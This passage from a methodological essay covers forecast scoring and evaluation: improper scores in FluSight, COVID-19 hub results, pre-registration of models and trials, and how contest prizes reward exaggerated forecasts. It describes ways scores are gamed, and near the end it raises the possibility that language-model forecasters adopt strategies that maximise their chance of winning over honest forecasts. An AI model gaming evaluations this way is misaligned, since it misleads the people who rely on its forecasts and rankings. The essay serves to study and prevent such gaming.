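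$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} = -0.270$$

If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of week 4, the score is 0, the best possible, whichever of the three weeks is correct.

In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes week 4 has a one-in-three chance and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have a one-in-six chance each. Reporting these beliefs gives an expected score of −0.637. The forecaster can raise it to −0.462, the best possible, by reporting 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4, the most likely week.

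Bracher also took real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had made for the 2016–17 season and rewrote them to exploit the score. This improved the team's average score on all seven targets. For illness one week ahead, the average rose from −0.30 to −0.19, but the new forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose, but forecasters routinely tune models to the metric in use, so they could have exploited it without knowing.

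The organisers chose the score for practical reasons: they wanted to measure whether a forecast was accurate enough to be useful, and small revisions to the data hardly affect a score that allows a margin. Reich and colleagues published a reply to Bracher that discussed which scores are useful in public health. The FluSight Network was a group of teams that built a joint ensemble. In a separate paper, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, members of the network accepted that the score could encourage teams to alter their forecasts but said that their own teams had not done so. They had tuned most of the individual models to the proper, single-bin score but the ensembles to the multi-bin score, which Bracher had described as a way that forecasts could be distorted unintentionally. Choosing weights for existing forecasts leaves less room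 for distortion than reshaping each forecast.

FluSight switched to the single-bin score in the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the reply. Bracher had suggested that organisers could still report an easily understood measure alongside the proper score.

FluSight cut off scores at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, but Bracher and colleagues note that this makes the score improper. A forecaster gains a tiny amount by stating zero for any outcome with a probability below about 1 in 8,000. This problem disappeared when FluSight moved to quantiles and the WIS.

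### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the hub's baseline and ensemble. Their main measure was relative WIS, which is 1 for the baseline and lower for better models. The ensemble and 17 of the 26 models from outside teams beat the baseline.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative absolute error | Share of outcomes inside 95% interval |
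|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

Covid19Sim's single-number forecasts were more accurate than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its WIS was worse. The epiforecasts model's intervals contained the outcome almost as often as the baseline's, yet its WIS was three times worse. Neither single-number accuracy nor interval coverage would have been enough to judge these models.

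The ensemble's lead over the next two models is small and hard to test rigorously, because the errors are correlated across states and weeks. Its consistency is better evidence in its favour. It was the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 states, territories and other areas tested, and it ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, though it ranked first less often than any other model.

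Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead, but more models beat the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11). The baseline predicts no change, a fair guess for one week that becomes poor by four weeks, and its average WIS rose from 35.8 to 70.1 between those horizons. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were about three to four times as large as at one week.

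The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. The researchers chose the waves after the fact, and warn that judging models only at turning points creates the same problem as scoring weather forecasters only on disasters.

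### Influenza seasons since the pandemic

When FluSight resumed in 2021–22, its target was hospital admissions. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline that season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. In 2023–24, only nine models did worse than the baseline, and the ensemble did better than all but one of the 28 models that CDC compared it with.

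Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports in its *season summary 2025* that the best model for 2024–25 had an average WIS of 128.6, compared with 139.7 for Delphi's own model and 140.8 for the ensemble. The ensemble's error was about 9% higher than the best model's, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best. Hines and colleagues, whose review includes that season, found the ensemble among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best.

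In the 2025–26 season, accuracy again declined when admissions changed quickly, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026). That week's ensemble combined 41 forecasts from 32 groups and predicted between 310 and 4,200 national admissions for the week ending 18 April. CDC also issues an outlook before each season. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak fell within the range forecast in August 2025, but the individual diseases did not follow the course that the experts had expected.

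### Revised data

Hospitals and health departments often correct their figures, so an evaluator must decide which version to score against. FluSight's organisers chose in advance to score 2015–16 forecasts against the data published for week 28, in July (*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*). For 2025–26, CDC told teams that it would score against finalised figures and that they should allow for uncertainty in the first reports. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the epidemic and the corrections. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list incomplete first reports among their main difficulties.

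The COVID-19 hub chose Johns Hopkins University's death counts as the record for scoring forecasts. Cramer and colleagues used the version of 16 November 2021 and left out figures first published in the previous two weeks, which were still likely to change. They also left out 11 negative weekly counts, which arose when some states removed "probable" deaths from their totals. They had to make some of these decisions after the outcomes were known, but they found that removing individual outlying or revised figures hardly changed the rankings.

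### Missing and late forecasts

Under early FluSight rules, a missing forecast scored −10, the same as a forecast that gave the actual outcome zero probability. This strongly discouraged teams from skipping hard weeks, but it also punished them for technical failures. CDC later made all targets and locations optional, and in the first seasons of hospital forecasts it let teams withhold forecasts that they thought were poorly calibrated. Letting teams choose what to submit makes sense for an agency that wants useful forecasts, but it makes the teams harder to compare.

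Evaluators have partly dealt with this by requiring a minimum number of forecasts. Cramer and colleagues included only models with complete forecasts for at least 25 locations in at least 60% of the weeks, and CDC required 75% of all forecasts for 2023–24. Each team in the COVID-19 evaluation also had to name one primary model in advance. This prevented teams from entering several models and being judged on whichever happened to score best, which the AI Weather Quest allows.

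Relative WIS corrects for some of the remaining gaps. The evaluator calculates the ratio of average scores for every pair of models, then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios. A team that forecasts only quiet weeks gains little, because other models' scores are also low in those weeks. The method cannot fully correct for a team that skips the weeks when it expects its model to do worse than the others.

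Teams submitted or changed about 6% of the COVID-19 forecasts more than 24 hours after the deadline. Cramer and colleagues scored the corrected versions, which meant trusting the teams' public statements that they were correcting coding errors and had used only data available before the deadline. The organisers of the California earthquake experiment were stricter and kept faulty original forecasts in their main test.

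### Changed targets

Hospital admissions are a more specific measure of influenza than visits for influenza-like illness, but the new reporting system had started only during the pandemic. This left modellers with little history from which to learn seasonal patterns, as *Flusion* (2024) describes. Its model, the one that beat the ensemble in 2023–24, drew on several data sources. The change of measure also meant that Hines and colleagues had to use one metric for the older seasons and another for the newer ones, so their scores do not directly show whether forecasts improved between the two periods.

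In October 2025, CDC added the share of emergency department visits due to influenza as an optional target, partly so that it could switch to that target if hospital data became unavailable or the forecasts did poorly. But that autumn's government shutdown paused the release of the emergency department data. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects forecasts for cities and their surroundings, announced that if the shutdown lasted until its first deadline, it would accept forecasts only for New York City. It would add the other places on the first Wednesday after the data release resumed. Nosek and colleagues recommend registering this kind of decision rule.

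### A reporting checklist

The hubs' rules do not cover researchers who publish epidemic forecasts elsewhere. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist for them, called EPIFORGE. Six organisers drafted 20 items, and 46 modellers and users of forecasts rated each from 1 to 10 over three rounds. Items that averaged 8 or more were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and the rest were discussed at a meeting in January 2020.

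Under the final checklist, researchers should define their targets, state whether they made the forecasts in real time or afterwards, and share the data and code or explain why they can't. They should report how many models they considered at each stage of validation and whether they were kept from seeing the test data. They should also justify the metric and the horizon, compare the results with a simple benchmark where possible, and explain the uncertainty in plain language.

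EPIFORGE covers only reporting. A paper with a weak baseline can satisfy it by describing and defending that baseline. Proving that the analysis plan came before the analysis requires registering the plan in advance, because a checklist completed afterwards cannot establish the order.

*A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* used the EPIFORGE checklist to score how well studies that map the risk of diseases spread by *Aedes* mosquitoes report their work. The reviewers gave each paper 0 to 2 points on each of nine criteria they based on the checklist, and rated totals below 10 "low" and those above 15 "very high". Because the criteria had equal weight, a paper could make up for a missing validation with good marks elsewhere. The checklist was also written mainly for short-term forecasts rather than risk maps.

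### A file standard for ecology

Ecologists have a similar standard for forecast files. *A community convention for ecological forecasting* (Dietze, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) sets out common formats for forecasts of anything from animal populations to lake conditions, and requires information about each model and its sources of uncertainty. More than 90 teams used drafts of the convention in a forecasting challenge. The convention does not impose a common metric or baseline.

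## Pre-registering a predictive model: the template, the trial and the limits

A researcher who builds a prediction model alone, on existing data, has no weekly deadline and no organiser to hold back the answers. The usual safeguard is to fit candidate models to a training set, compare them on a separate validation set, and score the chosen model once on a third, test set. Hofman and colleagues, who supplied the example about predicting re-posts, think this routine leaves too many decisions open, so they propose adding a short pre-registration form.

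### How a result can bend

The running example is a researcher who wants to predict depression in teenagers from a large school survey. Several questions could be used to measure depression, such as how happy or how hopeless a student feels. The researcher can predict a yes-or-no outcome or a point on a scale, drop students with missing answers or fill in those answers, and choose among several metrics. A researcher who expects drug use to matter may settle on the outcome and metric for which the drug questions improve the predictions most.

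The researcher can do all of this without using the test set, and the final score may be a fair estimate of how well the model predicts the chosen target. But if the researcher chose that target because it was easy to predict, the score is a poor guide to how predictable depression is.

Reusing the test set does a different kind of damage, because it makes the score itself too high. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores each on the same 400 test cases. Each score has a standard error of

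$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 83.7%, or 1.87 standard errors above the true score. In practice, the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A researcher can get a similar gain by trying several random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and reporting only the best score. Researchers may also spend far longer tuning their own model than the baseline.

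### The two forms

The template has two parts, because the researcher has to fix the problem before training and the model before testing.

| When | What the researcher states |
|---|---|
| Before any training | Research question; outcome and how it is measured; input variables; training data; test data; filtering and transformations; metrics, with any thresholds; baselines; anything else |
| After validation, before testing | Prediction method; training details, including seeds, settings and computing budget; any earlier access to the test data; secondary analyses; changes to the earlier answers |

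Before filling in the first part, researchers may look for missing values and check the range of each variable, but they must not examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. Between the first and second parts, they can try as many models as they like.

Researchers therefore don't have to name the model class, such as a neural network or a decision tree, in the first part. A researcher who compares a thousand models on the validation set and then tests only one of them gets an unbiased test score for that one. Naming the class in advance would rule out useful experiments without reducing bias in the score. The exception is a study about a particular class of model.

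The sample answers for predicting who survived the *Titanic* are less specific than the template requires. The metrics entry lists one set of measures "OR" another. Hofman's team may have meant these as alternative examples, but a researcher who submitted that answer could still choose the metric after seeing the results. The entry for changes lists the removal of passengers' sex and age from the inputs without giving a reason.

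Researchers can copy the forms from a public code repository into their own repositories, according to *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023). Version-control software then records the date of each part.

### Six students and a survey

Hofman's team watched six PhD students in machine learning at Northwestern University use the template in 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression from a 2016 survey of American 12th-graders, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible inputs. Beforehand, the team gave them training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each variable but not find the inputs that predicted best.

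Several students treated the first part as a list of options. One wanted to register both a yes-or-no and a scaled version of the outcome, and others had to be reminded to commit to their variables. The team thinks several would otherwise have tried both versions and let the training results decide. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean. During training, the student came to prefer using the most common value, but kept to the mean because of the form.

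The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan and look for the cause. The other three, although they had filled in the registration form, described steps such as changing the settings and testing again, which would bias the score unless they reported it. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration.

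Five of the six students saw benefits in pre-registration, and four said it would make researchers less likely to keep trying analyses until one gave good results. The students also worried about the time it takes, and one pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it unnoticed.

The study gives good evidence about where people struggle with the form, but little about whether the form makes published scores more accurate. It had no comparison group, and the researchers who designed the template ran the sessions and prompted students who gave vague answers. They also supplied the research question and the test set, and left out the question about baselines. A researcher working alone would have more freedom and no prompting.

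Hofman's team expects the template to help most where new data are hard to get. It should help less on a standard benchmark, where the organisers have already fixed the target and the metric, or at a company that receives new data every day and will eventually discover any overfitting.

### Registering a theory's predictions

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a large public registry, offers a pre-registration form for social scientists who use a theory to predict events such as elections or wars. Its designer, the political scientist Andrew Cesare Miller, examined predictions in leading international relations journals. Miller says in the Center's *Introducing the Theory-Based Predictions in Social Science Preregistration Template* that only about 1% of the articles with predictions included one that events could prove wrong. The predicted events were eight years away on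 average, and one was 78 years away. Miller therefore wants journals to publish registered predictions before anyone knows the outcome, with a link to the registration so that readers can check them later.

Hofman's template requires researchers to specify the problem in advance but not the method, whereas Miller's also requires them to specify the theory and the predictions. Under Miller's template, they must register as many as possible of the cases the theory applies to, so that they can't pick the easy ones. They name one primary metric and may add others as checks. Suggested baselines include prediction markets, AI models and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), but researchers can answer "N/A".

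The predictions are conditional, so a researcher may change a predicted outcome only if the conditions behind it have changed. For example, if a theory implies that two democracies will stay at peace and a coup then topples one of the governments, the researcher may revise the prediction. Without a revision, the case counts neither for nor against the theory.

This is fair to the theory, but somebody has to judge whether the conditions changed, and a researcher who does so after the outcome can discard failures. If 12 of 20 registered cases drop out, the other eight are also weak evidence. It would be safer to name an outside judge in the registration and report every dropped case.

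The commentary *Pre-registration of mathematical models* is more relaxed about changes to a plan, accepting that they are often desirable and valuing registration for making them visible. The protocol can be public from the start or stay hidden until publication. The commentary recommends registration especially for forecasting models, because their predictions can be checked against later events. *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, which offers a preregistration template for applying models of human thinking, likewise holds that researchers should always be free to deviate, though both positions depend on researchers declaring what they changed.

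### What happened in clinical trials

Medicine has the longest record of pre-registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient. In the registration, researchers name a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles that had checked 6,314 studies, almost all of them medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one mismatch between the registered and published primary outcomes, and between 50% and 75% had at least one for secondary outcomes. Many of the articles did not record whether the studies' researchers had disclosed the change, so some mismatches may be harmless.

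Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, avoided that problem by counting every openly declared change as correct. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and 58 of them (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. This count is stricter, because one missing or added secondary outcome was enough to include a trial. The trials correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five published none.

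The changes do not look random. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found inconsistencies in 33.4% of trials, and those trials reported larger treatment effects. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* covers 51 trials whose registered outcomes changed. In 31 of them, researchers recorded the change after the trial had finished collecting its main data, and in 19 after publication. For 90% of the trials, neither the registry nor the paper disclosed the change.

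These failures are visible only because the registries keep dated versions. Registration may still have reduced bias. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter, reports a 2015 finding by Kaplan and Irvin that the share of trials with statistically significant results fell substantially once registering primary outcomes became compulsory. The finding compares trials before and after that change, so other changes in medicine may have contributed to the fall.

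*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours to check each trial. Giving reviewers the registration details may not be enough, because when journals did this in an experiment described in the 2023 review, it had no detectable effect on discrepancies. Cummins and colleagues have built a tool that finds corresponding passages in a registration and a paper, then has a language model judge whether they agree. The user chooses what to compare and can check the quoted passages. They illustrate the tool with an invented trial and are still evaluating its accuracy.

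### Evidence from prediction models and machine learning

Researchers also register medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or a bad outcome. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published*, found 928 such studies in the main US registry, only 137 of which had a matching publication. Many of the studies were recent, so the team adjusted for follow-up time and estimated that about 27% are published within ten years of starting. The search may have missed some papers, but journals probably publish only a minority of the models that researchers plan. Researchers registered 74 of the studies (7.9%) after completing them.

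Pre-registration has been tried much less in machine-learning research. *The pre-registration experiment*, a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS (one of the field's largest conferences), and a 2021 successor tried a stricter system, in which reviewers accept a paper before its experiments are run. The organisers argued that the field rewards high scores, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. As of October 2025, AI research venues did not require pre-registration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

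In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) tested whether five ideas from physics could make language models smaller. Lu recorded predictions in a dated public repository, set a threshold for success and expected most of the ideas to pass, but none did. One was already in the literature, three failed outright, and the fifth had mixed results. Lu also keeps a catalogue from which nothing may be deleted, and 17 of its 18 finished studies had negative results. Without the dated predictions, readers could not tell these failures from exploratory work done without predictions.

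Lu also reports that a program meant to block publication of any study without a prior plan was not connected, and found no evidence that it ever had been. Lu calls the time stamp "a record, not a gate". The original analysis followed the plan but wrongly passed one of the registered checks, a correlation between measurements from two of the studies. The correlation came out at 0.52, but Lu later found that filler text made up an average of 84% of the positions in some of the data. With the filler removed, the correlation was 0.05.

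*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, lists each of its registered predictions as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers never reclassify an unscoreable prediction as a pass. They also set aside three random seeds before training and have not examined the resulting models, which they are keeping for later registered tests.

Researchers who study how AI agents behave have even more choices to make. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying factors such as the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three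 models with similar results and present them as proof of a robust effect.

These cases show that machine-learning researchers can register predictions and publish the failures. But researchers who volunteer may be unusually careful, so we can't tell from them how much bias a general requirement would remove.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that researchers can write the plan after seeing the results. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 trials that lacked a valid prior registration, of which 146 were registered late, with a median delay of 193 days. When the journal asked 72 authors who had registered late whether they had registered in advance, 60 wrongly said yes, so a signed promise is weak protection.

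A time stamp shows when a researcher lodged a plan, but not what they had already seen. This matters more in computing than in medicine, because a clinical trial takes months and an experiment on a small model can take minutes. Two of Lu's pilot studies were run and judged within about 15 minutes. A stronger safeguard is to keep the answers from the researcher. An organiser can withhold them, as in the M competitions, where the organisers also lodged their own predictions. Alternatively, the plan can concern events that have not happened yet.

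Pre-registration is also weak when the plan is vague. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2024), who reviewed protocols for medical prediction models, warn that a protocol is not enough if it omits key details. No checking tool can detect a departure from a plan that specifies nothing. Templates help because they have separate entries for the threshold, the seed and the treatment of missing data. The plan should be detailed enough that a stranger could use it and the data to calculate the final score without asking the researcher anything.

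Researchers can also lodge many plans and show only the one that worked. If each of 20 plans has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Registries that let researchers keep plans private make this easy. The solution is a registry that makes every plan public on a set date, as Sornette's team promised for its bubble forecasts. Lu's catalogue serves a similar purpose, though its keeper also runs the studies. Vaccaro's template asks researchers how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Those who lie risk exposure if anyone obtains the logs.

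Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to keep trying versions until one works. Others can use published code to repeat the final version, but it doesn't show them the abandoned ones.

Modellers most often object that good modelling needs exploration. *Don't Interfere with my Art* quotes a researcher who argues that most progress comes from unexpected results, and that science is largely an explanation after the fact. The usual reply is that registration only requires people to label exploration as such. Hofman's template goes further and leaves modellers free to explore between its two parts. Vaccaro would also let researchers register rules for changing their plans, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds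 90%.

A modeller writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* raises the more practical objection that she would need a great many registrations, because judging a model means returning to each decision and asking what else she might have built. A dated log of decisions suits this work better, and Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a template for reporting departures from a plan. But a log only describes the search for a model, so it cannot replace a fixed target and an unseen test set.

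*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes the deeper criticism that a registered plan can contain a statistical mistake, and that following it strictly can then produce a worse answer than abandoning it. Seismologists met this problem in Italy, where the agreed rules assumed that earthquakes cluster less than they do. Registration does not protect against such mistakes, as Lu's filler text also shows. A researcher who finds one can report the registered and corrected analyses side by side, much as the organisers of the California earthquake experiment did with one team's faulty forecasts.

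## Prizes and leaderboards: how rewards can undo a sound metric

An organiser can follow a registered plan and a proper scoring rule exactly and still collect dishonest forecasts. A proper rule makes honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who want the best expected score. Many contests give the whole reward to whoever comes first, and the forecast most likely to win often differs from the honest one.

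Suppose 100 forecasters compete for one prize on a single yes-or-no question, and the best Brier score wins. All of them believe that the event has a 60% chance, and 99 of them say so. The last forecaster has these options:

| Report | Chance of the prize | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 40% | 0.2401 |
| 60% | 1% (an equal share with the others) | 0.2400 |
| 61% | 60% | 0.2401 |
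| 100% | 60% | 0.4000 |

If 99 rivals all report 60%, a forecaster who reports anything higher wins outright if the event happens. Reporting 61% lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly, but a rival who reported 62% would then win if the event happened, and only a report of 100% can't be exceeded. If all 99 rivals moved to 100%, the last forecaster would do best to report something lower and win if the event did not happen. The reports would then depend more on guesses about rivals than on beliefs about the event.

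### Exaggeration in theory and in real contests

Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of winning.

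In 2017 Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, ran a competition to predict US college basketball games, with prizes for the top five. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and what his rivals would submit, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football forecasting tournament in the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay was leading the first tournament with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. The department later adopted the logarithmic score, but some players still bet everything on late matches and finished with an infinitely bad score.

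MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings. This would stop the late gambling but not the exaggeration in the 60% example, which doesn't depend on seeing any scores. MacKay also warns that a bonus for passing a threshold distorts forecasts, whereas a bonus proportional to a proper score does not.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski's team proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Once the rivals have reported, a forecaster's report determines only which outcomes would bring the prize. The questions have finitely many possible outcomes but there are infinitely many probabilities to report, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of those reports loses nothing by submitting another.

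Their solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF. For a single question, it works as follows:

1. Each of the $n$ forecasters starts with a $1/n$ chance of winning.
2. The organiser scores each forecast with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.
3. The organiser compares each forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's, and raises or lowers that forecaster's chance by the difference divided by $n$.
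4. The organiser draws the winner at random, using these chances.

If $R_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score, the chance of winning is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right)$$

The chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they can raise their chance only by raising their own expected score, and under a proper rule they do that by reporting honestly. The subtraction comes from an earlier payment scheme in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Dividing each score by the total instead would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and forecasters could gain by misreporting.

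The lottery reverses the incentive for the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90%:

| Report | Expected chance if the top score wins | Expected chance under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

With several questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across them and hold one draw. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the questions are related, and the most accurate forecaster has the best chance.

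But under the formula, no forecaster's chance of winning exceeds $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Exaggerating also carries little penalty. In the example with 100 forecasters, reporting 100% instead of 60% lowers the chance of winning only from 1% to 0.84%. Organisers also can't use the logarithmic score, because it is unbounded.

A second version holds a separate draw for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters believe the questions are unrelated.

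This version also needs a great many questions. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes against 99 rivals who are certain and wrong every time. Over 100 questions, the perfect forecaster wins two draws on average and each rival wins about one. About two of the 99 rivals will win four or more by luck, so the prize will probably go to someone who got every question wrong.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculated that with 100 forecasters, the original guarantee required on the order of a million questions to choose someone whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities was within 0.1 of the best. This is a loose standard, since a forecaster who was 30 percentage points off on every question would come within 0.1 of a perfect one. They proved that the number of questions needs to grow only in proportion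 to $n \log n$, instead of $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of forecasters. That number is still too high for most contests. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions.

They propose a lottery that needs fewer questions, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the forecaster's total score and $\eta$ is a small number set by the organiser. Forecasters may gain by reporting something slightly different from what they believe, but any report too far from their belief gives them a worse chance than some other report would, whatever their rivals do. A smaller $\eta$ keeps reports closer to honest but requires more questions. The number of questions needed grows only with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of forecasters, and no method can achieve a better rate even when everyone is honest.

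### Why the best forecaster may not win

The most accurate forecaster can lose a tournament even when everyone forecasts honestly. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 honest contestants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

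The reason is easiest to see when every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an average total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. That contestant has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Against 20 such rivals, whose scores are independent in this special case, the perfect forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time. The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones happen to err in the right direction.

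Comparisons between two people are more reliable. In the same simulated tournaments, a contestant whose typical error was 5 points smaller than a rival's scored better about 75% of the time. Comparisons also become more reliable with more questions. MacKay calculates that, when events are close to coin flips, a forecaster who is 10 points off beats one who gives the true probabilities 16% of the time over 100 questions, but 2% over 400.

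Aldous's result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised everyone's errors, the more accurate contestants again became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulations also assume that contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them will make forecasts that differ from the rest by luck.

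There is also evidence of skill. Aldous quotes research in which superforecasters, chosen for their high ranks, stayed accurate for two more years across hundreds of questions. The organisers had put them in elite teams, which may have helped. Still, a high rank that lasts over several tournaments is much better evidence of skill than a single win.

The winning margin also matters, because a small one can be due to luck. For two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 10 points, MacKay suggests trusting a difference in mean Brier score over 100 questions only if it exceeds 0.02. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 and says the win was probably luck.

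### Betting on one hidden event

Adding questions does not help if they all depend on the same event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who must answer many questions about US politics in 2025. The honest approach is to estimate each answer under a Republican and a Democratic president, then average the two estimates, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A forecaster who mainly wants to come first should instead pick one party and answer every question as if it were certain to win.

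They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a second coin will land heads two-thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, one-third of the time. Contestants must forecast a long series of flips of the second coin without seeing the hidden one. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which has a logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who always says two-thirds averages 0.64 after a hidden head and 0.87 after a hidden tail, or about 0.75 overall, which is worse than the honest score. But if another gambler always says one-third, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long series.

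Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, explain that such a series effectively tests only one event, however many flips it contains. They prove that the lottery needing fewer questions still works if each question is strongly linked to only a limited number of others. However, their guarantee requires 100 times as many questions when that limit is ten times as high.

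Paleka's team quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, including by looking for predictions that few competitors shared. A similar effect can occur in tests of AI models even if nobody gambles on purpose. If researchers test many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to suit that year's events may rank first. Paleka's team says it is unclear whether current language models adopt such strategies themselves.

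One proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that the outcome of any one election is unknown in only one of them. A gambler who must guess a 50–50 event correctly in each of five periods succeeds about 3% of the time.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

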